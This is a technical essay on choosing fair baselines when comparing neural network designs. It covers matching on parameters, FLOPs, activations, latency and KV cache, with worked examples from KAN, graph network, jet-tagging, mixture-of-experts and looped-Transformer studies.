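Most of a KAN's FLOPs come from the term that starts with 9*K*. To evaluate a spline, the network first tests whether the input falls in each interval, then builds each higher order by combining neighbouring pieces of the order below. Yu and colleagues counted the tests as free and every arithmetic operation as one FLOP.

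With five intervals and order 3, each KAN connection has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 parameters and takes 27 × 9.5 + 10 − 7.5 + 3 = 262 FLOPs, or 23.8 FLOPs per parameter. An MLP connection has one parameter and takes two FLOPs, so at equal parameters the KAN uses about 12 times the FLOPs. Over the settings that Yu and colleagues tried, from 3 to 20 intervals and orders 2 to 5, this multiple ranges from 7 to 23.

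A small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer and 10 outputs, shows how different the two matched baselines are. The figures leave out the fixed activation functions:

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN (*G* = 5, *K* = 3) | 8 | 69,890 | 1,664,224 |
| MLP matched on parameters | 88 | 69,970 | 139,744 |
| MLP matched on FLOPs | 1,048 | 833,170 | 1,664,224 |

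The size of the matched MLP also depends on how parameters are counted. *PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an alternative to KANs, counts one parameter fewer per connection, so the parameter-matched MLP is 9% smaller at these settings. It also gives a small example in which a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 FLOPs and an MLP with 25 parameters needs 36. The paper's own formula gives at least 612 FLOPs for the KAN, so the published gap is, if anything, too small.

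Yu and colleagues trained both designs on 28 tasks. On the eight image tasks the MLP won at equal parameters and at equal FLOPs, and it also won both audio tasks. On eight general machine-learning datasets it won six, tied one and lost one. The choice of budget changed the results on CoLA and on formula fitting. On CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, the KAN appeared better at equal parameters and the MLP at equal FLOPs. On eight tasks of fitting a mathematical formula, where KANs had looked most promising, the KAN won seven at equal parameters. At equal FLOPs it won two, lost one and was roughly level on five. Yu and colleagues still conclude that KANs are better for formulas. Their results support that when parameters are limited, but hardly when compute is, and KANs also run slowly in practice.

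They then tested which part of the KAN produced its wins. An MLP with learned splines in place of its usual activation functions matched or beat the KAN on all eight formula tasks and caught up on the two machine-learning datasets where the KAN had tied or won. The splines helped little on images. Placing the spline before or after the weights made no significant difference, and neither did giving each connection its own spline instead of using one per input or output. The gain therefore came from the spline activation and did not require a separate curve on each connection, the KAN's distinctive feature.

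The MLP's advantage held in two other checks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with LBFGS, the networks' relative strengths stayed largely the same. To test forgetting, they trained each network on the digits 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9. At 0.4 million parameters, the MLP kept an average accuracy of 75.6% over the three groups, while the KAN kept 31.7% and forgot the first two groups entirely. The KAN did no better at equal FLOPs.

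Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test-set score at any point during training, which is a serious flaw because the test set helped to choose the result. This inflates both designs' scores, but not necessarily by the same amount. The settings listed for the machine-learning datasets multiply out to 288 combinations for KANs and 24 for MLPs, and a design with more attempts has more chances to score high by luck. That bias favours the KAN, so the MLP's wins are more convincing and the KAN's seven wins on formulas are less so. Using a separate validation set to choose the training point and settings would have avoided the problem.

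### Benchmarks with a fixed size rule

Some benchmarks set a budget in advance for every network. Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* for networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Earlier papers had differed in their data splits, training settings and model sizes. Dwivedi and colleagues set two budgets, 100,000 parameters for every task and 500,000 for testing how well a design scales up, and chose the number and width of the layers to fit. They trained each network with four seeds and stopped any run that reached 12 hours. They said that finding the best settings for each network would have taken too much computation, so they compared designs within a common limit on parameters and time.

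*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* reports the actual parameter counts, which show how closely the networks followed the size rule. On PATTERN, an artificial dataset, the nominally 100,000-parameter networks ranged from 100,884 to 109,936 parameters. On a dataset of scientific collaborations, the networks had only about 40,000.

Having two budgets turned out to be important. The table gives the accuracy of six networks on CLUSTER, a task of finding communities in artificial graphs:

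| Network | About 100,000 parameters | About 500,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 60.4% | 73.8% |
| GIN | 58.4% | 64.7% |
| MoNet | 58.1% | 66.4% |
| GAT | 57.7% | 70.6% |
| GCN | 53.4% | 68.5% |
| GraphSage | 50.5% | 63.8% |

At the larger size, GIN drops from second place to fifth, and GCN goes from nearly five points behind MoNet to two points ahead of it. GatedGCN leads at both sizes, but the order of the networks below it at the smaller budget is a poor guide to their order at the larger one. The smaller networks had 4 layers and the larger ones 16, so the change in ranking could come from depth as much as from parameter count.

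The largest weakness of a parameter budget is that it does not limit FLOPs or time. On images of digits converted to graphs, GIN had 105,434 parameters and needed 39 seconds for each pass through the training data. RingGNN, a more elaborate design with 105,398 parameters, needed 2,946 seconds, 75 times as long. It hit the time limit after 14 passes on average, while GIN completed 128, and it scored 11.35%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With 505,182 parameters, the same design reached 91.9%. We can therefore learn little about the design from its score at the smaller budget, except that it is slow and hard to train. The benchmark also tested only two initial learning rates, and other researchers later improved several of the older networks by re-tuning them.

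The budgets lasted because they let a newcomer compare scores without retraining every earlier model. Six years later, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, still used about 100,000 or 500,000 parameters on these datasets. Their sheaf networks replace the single weight on each link of a graph with a small learned matrix. Fiorini and colleagues copied the baseline scores from a 2025 study and reused its training pipeline, changing only the layer that passes information between nodes. On CIFAR-10, with images converted to graphs, their best network scored 67.5%, compared with 77.2% for the best older design in the table. Of the 2,016 planned combinations of settings, 18 could not be built within the budget, so the fixed size rule excluded them regardless of how they might perform at a larger size.

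### Equal FLOPs, unequal parameters

A FLOPs budget likewise leaves the parameter count free to vary. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times a second, and electronic filters have about ten microseconds to decide which collisions to keep. Part of the job is to identify jets, the sprays of particles that short-lived particles leave behind. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a small network for this, PHAT-JeT, in *Patch Hierarchical Attention Transformer for Efficient Particle Jet Tagging*. To separate the effect of its design from that of its compute, they resized each rival network's hidden layers to bring its FLOPs close to PHAT-JeT's. They also gave two rivals, Linformer and SAL-T, a component of PHAT-JeT that mixes information between neighbouring particles.

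| Network | Accuracy | Parameters | FLOPs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHAT-JeT | 81.80% | 6,700 | 1.31 |
| Linformer with the added component | 81.55% | 10,100 | 1.36 |
| SAL-T with the added component | 81.52% | 5,400 | 1.33 |
| Point Transformer V3 | 80.93% | 22,400 | 1.24 |
| PointNet | 75.04% | 9,800 | 1.35 |

The models' FLOPs differ by at most 10%, but their parameter counts differ by a factor of four. Point Transformer V3 has over three times as many parameters as PHAT-JeT and scores lower, so parameter count can't explain PHAT-JeT's lead over it. Parameter count could explain part of the lead over SAL-T, which has a fifth fewer parameters than PHAT-JeT.

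Wang and colleagues also published scores for the same two baselines before resizing. Increasing Linformer from 0.64 to 1.36 million FLOPs raised its accuracy from 81.45% to 81.55%, and increasing SAL-T from 0.75 to 1.33 million raised its accuracy from 81.49% to 81.52%. If roughly doubling the FLOPs adds 0.1 points or less, a 10% mismatch is negligible next to PHAT-JeT's lead of a quarter of a point.

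The FLOPs of PHAT-JeT are less certain. The paper's tables list versions with 6,694 parameters at 0.93, 0.95 and 1.31 million FLOPs, with no explanation for the gap. If the version in the comparison has one of the lower figures, the rival models had about 40% more FLOPs, which gave them an advantage but would not change the conclusion.

### Poor shapes and best curves

The main objection to size-matched baselines is that resizing can produce a network nobody would choose to build. On a harder set of jets, Wang and colleagues scaled an ordinary Transformer down to PHAT-JeT's 1.24 million FLOPs. The smaller Transformer had about 1,000 parameters, compared with 6,800 for PHAT-JeT, and scored 56.2%, compared with 65.4%.

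The cause is the attention step, which compares every particle with every other. With 128 particles and a width of *d*, those comparisons take 4 × *d* × 128 × 128 FLOPs per layer, so a single layer with a width of about 19 would use the whole budget. PHAT-JeT compares particles only within groups of ten, which takes about a thirteenth of the FLOPs and leaves room for more weights. This comparison is good evidence that full attention is a poor choice for a filter with 1.24 million FLOPs, but not that it is a poor choice in general, since a much larger network based on it, with 340 million FLOPs, scored 83.6% on the same test.

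Matching sizes can also hurt the new design. The narrowest KANs that Yu and colleagues trained had hidden layers of two units, which on the digit images would force all 784 inputs through two numbers. Language models are less sensitive to shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that drastic changes of shape at a fixed parameter count moved the loss by only about 3%, though that is still more than many new designs claim to gain.

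The best method is to train both designs at many sizes and shapes and compare the best results at each budget. Yu and colleagues varied the width and depth of both networks, the activation function of the MLPs and the splines of the KANs, and plotted every result against its parameter count. For each design, they drew a curve through the best accuracy at each size, and they did the same for FLOPs. A badly shaped network falls below the curve, so it doesn't count against its design, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which dimension to resize. No two networks need to match exactly because the comparison is between curves.

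McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, used size sweeps to compare networks that predict the effect of eddies too small for a fluid simulation's grid. They asked whether it helps to build rotation into the network, so that turning the input always turns the prediction with it, or whether the network can learn this from rotated examples. For the networks that see neighbouring points as well as the point itself, they fixed the depth at four layers and trained seven widths of each kind, chosen so that both kinds covered the same range of parameter counts. The network with built-in rotation gave the most accurate predictions in every test of new conditions, with about half the parameters of the other kind. This result is more convincing than an advantage at one matched size because it holds over a range of sizes.

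The sweep also has limitations. McConkey and colleagues varied only the width of these networks, so their curves show the best results only for four-layer networks. They trained each configuration with one seed and relied on consistent trends instead of error bars. For each design, they used the learning rate at which its largest network trained stably, which may have held back the smaller ones. They also matched parameters but not FLOPs. The network with built-in rotation keeps its hidden features in sets of 24, one for each way of turning a cube onto itself, and shares weights across each set. It therefore uses each stored weight about 24 times as often as an ordinary convolution does, so its advantage in parameters comes with much more compute.

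Comparing curves of each design's best result at each size takes far more training runs than comparing a single matched pair, which rules it out for the largest models. Where loss changes smoothly with size, researchers can train fewer models and fit a scaling law. The two sweeps must cover overlapping sizes, since a curve that stops at 50,000 parameters doesn't show how a design performs at 100,000. Each design also needs a similar number of attempts at each budget, because extra attempts give a design more chances at a good result.

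## When parameters, FLOPs and speed rank models differently

Comparing two designs by plotting a curve for each still requires choosing a measure for the horizontal axis, such as parameters, FLOPs or speed, and that choice can change which design is ahead. *The Efficiency Misnomer*, by Dehghani and colleagues, is about this problem. Earlier, *ShuffleNet V2* (2018), a paper on lightweight image networks, had described FLOPs as only an indirect measure of speed, and Dollár and colleagues had compared several measures of model complexity with running time.

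Dehghani and colleagues compared standard, Universal and Switch Transformers on the same Google TPU chips. A Universal Transformer reuses one layer's weights at every depth, so it has few parameters but computes as much as an ordinary deep network. A Switch Transformer stores many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only one of them, so it has many parameters but needs little extra compute. When they plotted quality against parameter count, the Universal Transformer was close to the best trade-off and the Switch Transformer fell behind the standard one. Against FLOPs or speed, the Switch Transformer did very well and the Universal Transformer lost its advantage.

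The same thing can happen without reused or idle weights. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small image Transformer in two ways, by adding layers and by widening them:

| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D48 (deep) | 48 | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
| W3072 (wide) | 12 | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
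| W4096 (wider) | 12 | 173.1 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3% |

At equal FLOPs, the deep network scores 3.5 points higher but takes nearly twice as long per image. The wider network takes about as long as the deep one and scores 1.5 points higher, but it uses 76% more FLOPs. So depth looks better at equal FLOPs, and width looks better at equal time per image.

### Why parameter count is the least reliable measure

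Dehghani and colleagues conclude that any single measure can mislead and that parameter count is the worst. Researchers often use parameter count as a proxy for a network's capacity, or how much it could learn. That works reasonably well for different sizes of one design, but how much each parameter adds to capacity differs between designs.

For example, the image Transformer ViT-Base cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches 8 pixels wide, it has 86.5 million parameters, uses 78.5 billion FLOPs per image and takes 7.17 ms per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters but uses 0.93 billion FLOPs and takes 0.11 ms. The version with larger patches therefore has 10% more parameters but uses about one eighty-fourth of the FLOPs.

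Matching parameters can also distort a comparison between language models. ByT5 reads text as bytes instead of word pieces, so it doesn't need a large vocabulary table, and its designers enlarged the rest of the network to make up for the missing parameters. Looking up a row in a vocabulary table takes almost no arithmetic, but every token uses the weights in the layers, so ByT5 was much slower than the model whose parameter count it was meant to match.

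Matching FLOPs can also produce an unfair comparison. The Perceiver IO paper compared its model, which saves compute by shortening its input, with a BERT baseline shrunk until its FLOPs matched. This left BERT with 20 million parameters and 6 layers, against 425 million and 40 layers for Perceiver IO. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the shrunken BERT lacked capacity and would also have run substantially faster than Perceiver IO.

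### Why equal FLOPs can take unequal time

To run a layer, a processor has to receive an instruction, load the data, do the arithmetic and write the result back to memory. A FLOPs count covers only the arithmetic. Modern chips do arithmetic so quickly that the other steps often take longer.

**Memory traffic.** Dollár and colleagues captured much of the effect of memory traffic with a simple count, a network's *activations*, which is the total number of values its convolutional layers output. A layer with *w* channels, *r*×*r* positions and filters of size *K*×*K* needs *K*²*w*²*r*² multiply-adds but outputs only *wr*² values. Quadrupling the FLOPs by doubling the width therefore only doubles the activations, while quadrupling the FLOPs with more layers or a larger image also quadruples the activations.

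They scaled one network, EfficientNet-B0, in four ways and timed one pass through the ImageNet training images on eight GPUs. Across all the scaled versions, training time had a correlation of 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with FLOPs and 0.56 with parameters. Their comparison of different designs shows how far time and FLOPs can diverge:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Activations (millions) | Minutes per pass | ImageNet error |
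|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 21.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 49.5 | 19.2 | 17.4% |
| RegNetY, enlarged | 72.3 | 15.5 | 30.7 | 16.4 | 16.8% |

EfficientNet-B4 has the fewest parameters but takes the longest to train. The enlarged RegNetY uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs, yet it trains faster and makes fewer errors. Activations aren't a perfect guide to training time either. An enlarged RegNetZ has about as many activations as EfficientNet-B4 (51.3 million) but takes 33.2 minutes, because at 15.9 billion multiply-adds the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

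Memory traffic also affects speed in current language models. An ordinary Transformer carries one vector per token from layer to layer, and *hyper-connections* replace it with several parallel copies that the network mixes. *mHC* (2025) shows that this mixing takes little arithmetic but multiplies memory access roughly by the number of copies. A later version, *xHC* (2026), adds only 3.0% to the training FLOPs of a 28-billion-parameter model, but its extra running time comes mainly from memory traffic. On small devices, according to *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025), text generation speed depends more on how fast the chip loads the parameters than on how fast it computes. In that setting, parameter count should predict speed better than it usually does.

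**Sequential layers.** A GPU can process thousands of positions or channels at once, but a layer can't start until the previous one has finished. This is why Dehghani and colleagues' 48-layer network was slower than the 12-layer one with the same FLOPs.

Some operations within a layer are also easier to run in parallel than others. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed single convolutions on an Nvidia RTX 4090. When they made the filter larger and the image smaller in proportion, keeping the FLOPs constant, the time rose roughly with the square of the filter size. The same number of FLOPs ran faster when spread over many positions than over large filters.

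With 150 channels, the time also fell abruptly from 0.69 to 0.44 ms once the filter was wider than 19. Beyond that point these layers ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half the FLOPs. This is probably because Nvidia's software switches between convolution algorithms depending on the layer's size. In another test, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than their neighbours. GPUs also multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and pad the incomplete ones with zeros, so they do more arithmetic than the formula counts, as *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes. A researcher who widens a baseline one channel at a time to match FLOPs can therefore end up with an unusually slow width.

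Software overhead can make models with different FLOPs run at about the same speed. The CPU has to launch each operation on the GPU, and this takes about the same time whether the operation is large or small. If the GPU finishes before the next launch, it sits idle. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn et al., 2023) measured this with BERT running in PyTorch. Processing one text of 128 tokens took 13.6 ms, while four such texts or one text of 512 tokens took 13.4 ms. A version of BERT with layers twice as wide, and so roughly four times the FLOPs, also took 13.4 ms.

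Adding layers does add time, because each one needs more launches. The Funnel Transformer merges neighbouring tokens every four layers, so it does 42% less arithmetic than BERT and trains 33% faster. But each merging step adds launches, and Fernandez and colleagues found that the model was slower than BERT at inference, even at larger batch sizes.

Launch overhead matters most for small inputs. With more than about 16 texts per batch, BERT took nearly the same time in PyTorch as in software that compiles the whole network in advance. *Chopper* (2025), a study of language-model training, likewise found that the effect shrinks as batches and sequences grow. The overhead therefore mainly affects models that answer one request at a time and the small experiments researchers often use to test new designs.

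### KAN layers with matched FLOPs

Lacking an optimized kernel can slow a model more than any of these. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and chip makers have spent years tuning the kernels for matrix multiplication. Alves and Vicente tested several KAN variants as the feed-forward layers of small Transformers in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026). The Chebyshev variant keeps the two weight matrices of an ordinary MLP and replaces only the fixed activation function with learned polynomials. Its FLOPs are therefore within 1% of the MLP's, unlike those of the spline-based KANs that Yu and colleagues tested.

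| What Alves and Vicente measured | MLP | Chebyshev KAN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token, one feed-forward layer | 2.36 million | 2.37 million | 1.0 |
| One feed-forward layer, Apple M4 Pro | 2.14 ms | 20.06 ms | 9.4 |
| One feed-forward layer, Nvidia RTX A6000 | 0.60 ms | 3.32 ms | 5.5 |
| Whole model, one forward pass, Apple M4 Pro | 25.6 ms | 130.3 ms | 5.1 |
| Generating text, Apple M4 Pro | 309 ms | 550 ms | 1.8 |
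| Training for 8,000 steps, Apple M4 Pro | 562 s | 1,246 s | 2.2 |

The two matrix multiplications in the KAN layer took 2.03 ms on the Apple chip, about as long as the entire MLP layer. The polynomials took 18.4 ms, although they account for less than 1% of the FLOPs. The software evaluates them in many small steps, each with its own launch and memory access. Compiling the layer, which merges some of these steps automatically, cut its time to 10.1 ms, still more than four times the MLP's. Alves and Vicente think a KAN layer would need a hand-written kernel to be competitive, but nobody has shown how much of the gap such a kernel would close.

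In the smallest test, the two models had the same parameter count, 11.62 million, and the same average loss over three seeds, 0.2770. They would tie in a comparison matched on parameters or FLOPs, but the MLP could have taken more than twice as many steps in the same training time. The speed gap persisted at about 286 million parameters, where a KAN variant with learned rational functions processed about 290,000 tokens per second in training, compared with 508,000 for a gated MLP, and had a higher loss.

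### Should measured speed be the budget?

Speed matters to users, and *ShuffleNet V2* recommends measuring it directly on the target hardware. A researcher can control for time by resizing the baseline until both models take equally long. The researcher has to specify the chip, software version, numerical precision and batch size, and whether the models are matched on *latency* (how long one batch takes) or *throughput* (how many inputs are processed per second). A system that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second but a latency of one second.

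The objection to a time budget is that it partly measures engineering. Dehghani and colleagues point out that speed depends on the chip, the software library and even the programmer's skill. For example, their TPUs pad the sequence length to a multiple of 128. An image Transformer with 256 patches and one classification token has its 257 tokens padded to 384, which raises memory use by half. Averaging the patches instead of adding the extra token avoids this increase without changing the quality of the design.

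Established designs benefit most, because chip makers and library authors optimize what people already use. Dehghani and colleagues warn that faster-training methods attract more users and therefore more optimization, which can lock the field into them. *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (2026), which compares Transformers with built-in physical symmetries to standard ones, deals with this by applying known speed-ups to every architecture before timing it.

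FLOPs avoid these problems because they are the same on every machine, and researchers can calculate them without running the model. They also give a minimum running time, which is the number of FLOPs divided by the chip's peak speed. The MLP and KAN layers have nearly the same minimum, so the amount of arithmetic does not explain why the KAN layer is slower. But actual running times may be far above the minimum. Even the MLP layer ran at only 12% of the Apple chip's estimated peak speed, and the KAN layer ran at 1.3%.

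Correcting FLOPs with a formula hasn't solved the problem. Asperti and colleagues proposed a formula that discounts the FLOPs that run easily in parallel. It predicted running times well on a laptop GPU, but when Barba Roque and Cruz refitted it for the RTX 4090, it underestimated the time in most of their seven experiments, in the worst case by 82% of the measured range. They had to guess some details of the original fitting procedure, so the errors may not be due only to the newer chip.

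Counting memory traffic, the number of values a design reads and writes, is a better compromise. Like FLOPs, it can be calculated without running the model, but it includes costs that FLOPs miss, such as those *xHC* reports for its extra streams. Good code can reduce this traffic by merging operations, so the count still doesn't show how fast a well-engineered version would be.

### What reporting every measure achieves

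Each measure suits a different question:

| Measure | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Will the stored model fit on the device? | How often the network uses each weight |
| FLOPs | How much arithmetic does the design need on any chip? | Data movement, waiting and launch overhead |
| Activations or memory traffic | How much data must move? | Designs limited by arithmetic |
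| Latency or throughput | How long will users wait, and what will serving them cost? | Other chips and better code |
| Peak training memory | Can this hardware train the model at all? | Speed |
| Training time | What does a training run cost here? | Recipes tuned for a quick start |

The last blind spot arises because a model can improve quickly at first under some training recipes and then stall. Dehghani and colleagues show one large image network that learned faster on a short training schedule but ended up less accurate than it did on a long one.

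One measure may be enough to compare different sizes of one design, because the costs usually rise together. Using several becomes more important as the designs differ more. When Dollár and colleagues scaled a network in only one way, FLOPs had a correlation of 0.99 with training time, but this fell to 0.81 across four ways of scaling it. In *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) trained more than 45 image models with one pipeline and found that inference time had a correlation of only 0.48 with FLOPs and 0.02 with parameters. The two studies used different hardware, and Dollár and colleagues timed training instead of inference, but the weaker correlation across more varied designs is what the mechanisms above would predict.

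Nauen and colleagues tested models that were mostly meant to be more efficient than the plain Vision Transformer, and checked which were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and more efficient on the measure in question. The plain Transformer was Pareto optimal on inference speed, fine-tuning time and training memory, but not on the fourth measure, inference memory, where models that mix attention with convolutions did best. Many of the newer designs avoid attention's quadratic growth with sequence length, but the sequences in image classification are usually too short for this to help.

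Reporting several efficiency measures makes it harder for researchers to present only the flattering one, and it shows how widely a claim holds. A model that uses fewer FLOPs but runs slower than its rivals may be worth engineering effort, though someone choosing a model to deploy this month should probably pass it over. Nobody can time a model on every chip, so Dehghani and colleagues advise researchers to plot quality against every efficiency measure they can and limit their claims to the setup they tested.

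Efficiency metrics reported together can still overlap. *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* reports FLOPs, time and memory on both CPUs and GPUs, and energy use. Its energy figures are calculated from estimated energy per addition and multiplication, so they are closer to a weighted FLOPs count than to measured energy use. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reports GPU energy, training time and average power. In its tests, doubling the number of parallel streams increased both time and energy while average power fell slightly, which suggests the increases came from memory movement instead of extra arithmetic.

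## Matching several budgets at once: reused layers and mixtures of experts

Two designs break the usual link between parameters and FLOPs, which is why the ranking of the Universal and Switch Transformers reversed when Dehghani and colleagues changed the measure. Looped models, such as the Universal Transformer, use many FLOPs relative to their parameter count. Mixtures of experts (MoEs), such as the Switch Transformer, use few, because a small router sends each token to only one or a few of the model's alternative feed-forward blocks, called *experts*.

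The mismatch can be very large. One MoE in *SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 192 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token. Excluding the vocabulary tables, it stores 3.87 billion parameters (its *total* parameters) but uses only 209 million to process each token (its *active* parameters). A dense baseline, which uses all its weights for every token, needs about 18 times as many FLOPs if it matches the total count rather than the active count.

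### Total and active parameters

If an MoE beats a dense network with the same total parameters, the cause can't be extra storage or compute, because the MoE stores the same number of parameters and uses fewer FLOPs. A loss is only weak evidence against the MoE, because it uses fewer parameters on each token. Matching active parameters instead makes the FLOPs about equal. A loss then counts more clearly against the MoE, but a win could come from the extra parameters it stores.

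Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, used both kinds of matching to test whether experts change what the attention layer learns. They trained one-layer Transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, then removed the feed-forward layer's output and counted how many digits of the answer were still right. If many were, attention had taken over part of the computation. In the main comparison, the dense layer had 256 hidden units, and the MoE had four experts of 64 units each and used one expert per token.

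| Feed-forward layer | Hidden units stored | Hidden units used per token | Accuracy after removing the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 256 | 11.9% ± 3.6 |
| Narrow dense | 64 | 64 | 23.7% ± 5.3 |
| MoE, learned router | 256 | 64 | 44.3% ± 12.5 |
| MoE, random fixed router | 256 | 64 | 49.1% ± 9.5 |

Each figure is an average over five seeds. The dense layer and the MoE store the same number of weights, so extra parameters can't explain the 32-point gap between them. The gap could come from each token using fewer units in the MoE, so the table includes a narrow dense layer. That layer accounts for about 12 points. The other 21 or so appear only when the weights are divided among experts, and a learned router adds nothing detectable over a random one.

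Smithline and Mascioli then matched active parameters instead, using an MoE with gated experts. Each expert had as many parameters as the whole dense layer, so the MoE stored four times as many. Its lead over the dense layer fell from 29.8 points to 6.4. (The paper gives two scores for the gated MoE matched on total parameters. The lower one would make the first lead about 21 points, still more than three times the second.) If the effects of narrowness and division among experts simply added up, the second comparison should have kept most of the 21 points. The two factors evidently interact, so the share of an effect attributed to each control depends on which other controls are in place.

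The networks were tiny, and all those in the table scored 100% with the layer in place, so the experiment shows where a network does its computation but not which design is better. In a second task, counting repeated symbols, removing the layer left every variant near chance.

### Looped models under three different controls

Studies of looped models seem to contradict each other, mostly because they use different baselines. Three studies that matched different resources illustrate this.

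In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained two baselines for each looped model, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same FLOPs. They trained all the models on 250 billion tokens of text, and the largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The other columns are average accuracies in percent.

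| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Perplexity | Factual questions | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters, no loop | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| All 12 layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Middle 4 layers looped four times | 12 | 24 | 7.81 | 11.0 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| Same FLOPs, no loop | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

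Both looped models have lower perplexity than the 12-layer baseline and higher perplexity than the 24-layer one. They also score between the two baselines on factual questions, which depend on memorised knowledge. On simple reasoning tests, such as following a chain of variable assignments, both looped models beat the 24-layer model despite having half as many layers. The maths result is less certain, because the model that loops all its layers beat the 24-layer baseline by five points, while the one that loops only its middle layers fell one point short of it.

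Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held FLOPs per token equal. Every network ran 20 layers, with two at the start, 16 in the middle and two at the end. The middle 16 were either all distinct or a loop of 8, 4 or 2 layers run two, four or eight times, respectively. At the same width, the looped networks had 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of the unlooped one. In 116 runs over six compute budgets, the best looped model at each budget had a higher loss than the best unlooped one. The gap was 0.03–0.06 for two passes and 0.09–0.12 for eight.

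To say how much a repeat is worth, they replaced the parameter count in a scaling law with an effective count:

*N*ₑ = *N*₁ + *r*^φ × *N*ᵣ

Here *N*₁ is the number of parameters the network uses once, *N*ᵣ the number it repeats, and *r* the number of passes. A φ of 1 would mean that a repeated layer is as good as a new one, and a φ of 0 that repeating achieves nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. For example, in an eight-layer network that runs its four middle layers four times, the repeated layers count as 4 × 4^0.46 ≈ 7.6 layers. The other four bring the total to 11.6, but the network needs the compute of 20. At about 50 million parameters a layer, this 410-million-parameter model performs like an unlooped one of 580 million and takes as much compute to train as one of a billion.

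*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped models with unlooped Transformers that had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but let the looped models use more FLOPs. The looped model beat the Transformer at all four sizes from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At the largest size it scored 28.4 against 25.5 on Core, an average over a suite of language benchmarks. The looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, close to the Transformer with 1.3 billion. But it ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so it needed about 3.3 times the FLOPs of an unlooped model of its size, or roughly twice those of the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer.

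In another experiment, Prairie and colleagues also fixed the total training FLOPs, so that more loops meant fewer training tokens. At 140 million parameters, looped models scored lower than the unlooped model at the two smallest budgets and higher at the two largest. But the unlooped model could use extra FLOPs only to train on more text. By the 6*ND* rule, it saw about 540 tokens per parameter at the largest budget, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite about 20 as the best ratio for a dense model. A bigger unlooped model would probably have used the compute much better, so the experiment is a fair guide only for someone whose device can't hold more than 140 million parameters.

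A single value of φ between 0 and 1 is consistent with the loss results of all three studies. Because φ is above 0, a looped model beats an unlooped one with the same distinct layers, as in the equal-parameter comparisons, but because φ is below 1, it loses to a network that uses the same FLOPs with all layers distinct. The studies disagree more about which baseline to use than about how looped models behave.

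The exponent depends on the training recipe and the model design. Schwethelm and colleagues got 0.38 when they skipped the backward pass for the earlier loops, a common way to save compute, and 0.65 when they added hyper-connections between passes. With hyper-connections, the two-pass model matched or beat the unlooped baseline at some budgets, but the baseline did not have hyper-connections. The power law also fails as the number of passes grows. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, fitted several formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at sixteen. A formula in which the benefit of looping levels off had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power law.

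### The key-value cache as a third budget

Parameter count and FLOPs don't measure the size of a language model's *key-value cache*, which matters when the model generates long texts. The cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of layers the model runs. Each pass through a looped layer produces different keys and values, so each pass needs its own cache. In an example from *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model that loops 12 layers four times stores the weights of 12 layers but the caches of 48.

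In a real model, the cache can take more memory than the weights. According to *LoopKV* (2026), the looped model Ouro-1.4B, which runs 24 layers four times, needs 768 KiB of cache per token. The cache for a 4,096-token text therefore takes about 3.2 gigabytes, while the model's 1.4 billion weights take about 2.8 gigabytes at the same precision. Running the same layers only once would need a quarter of the cache, so matching parameter counts does not control for cache size.

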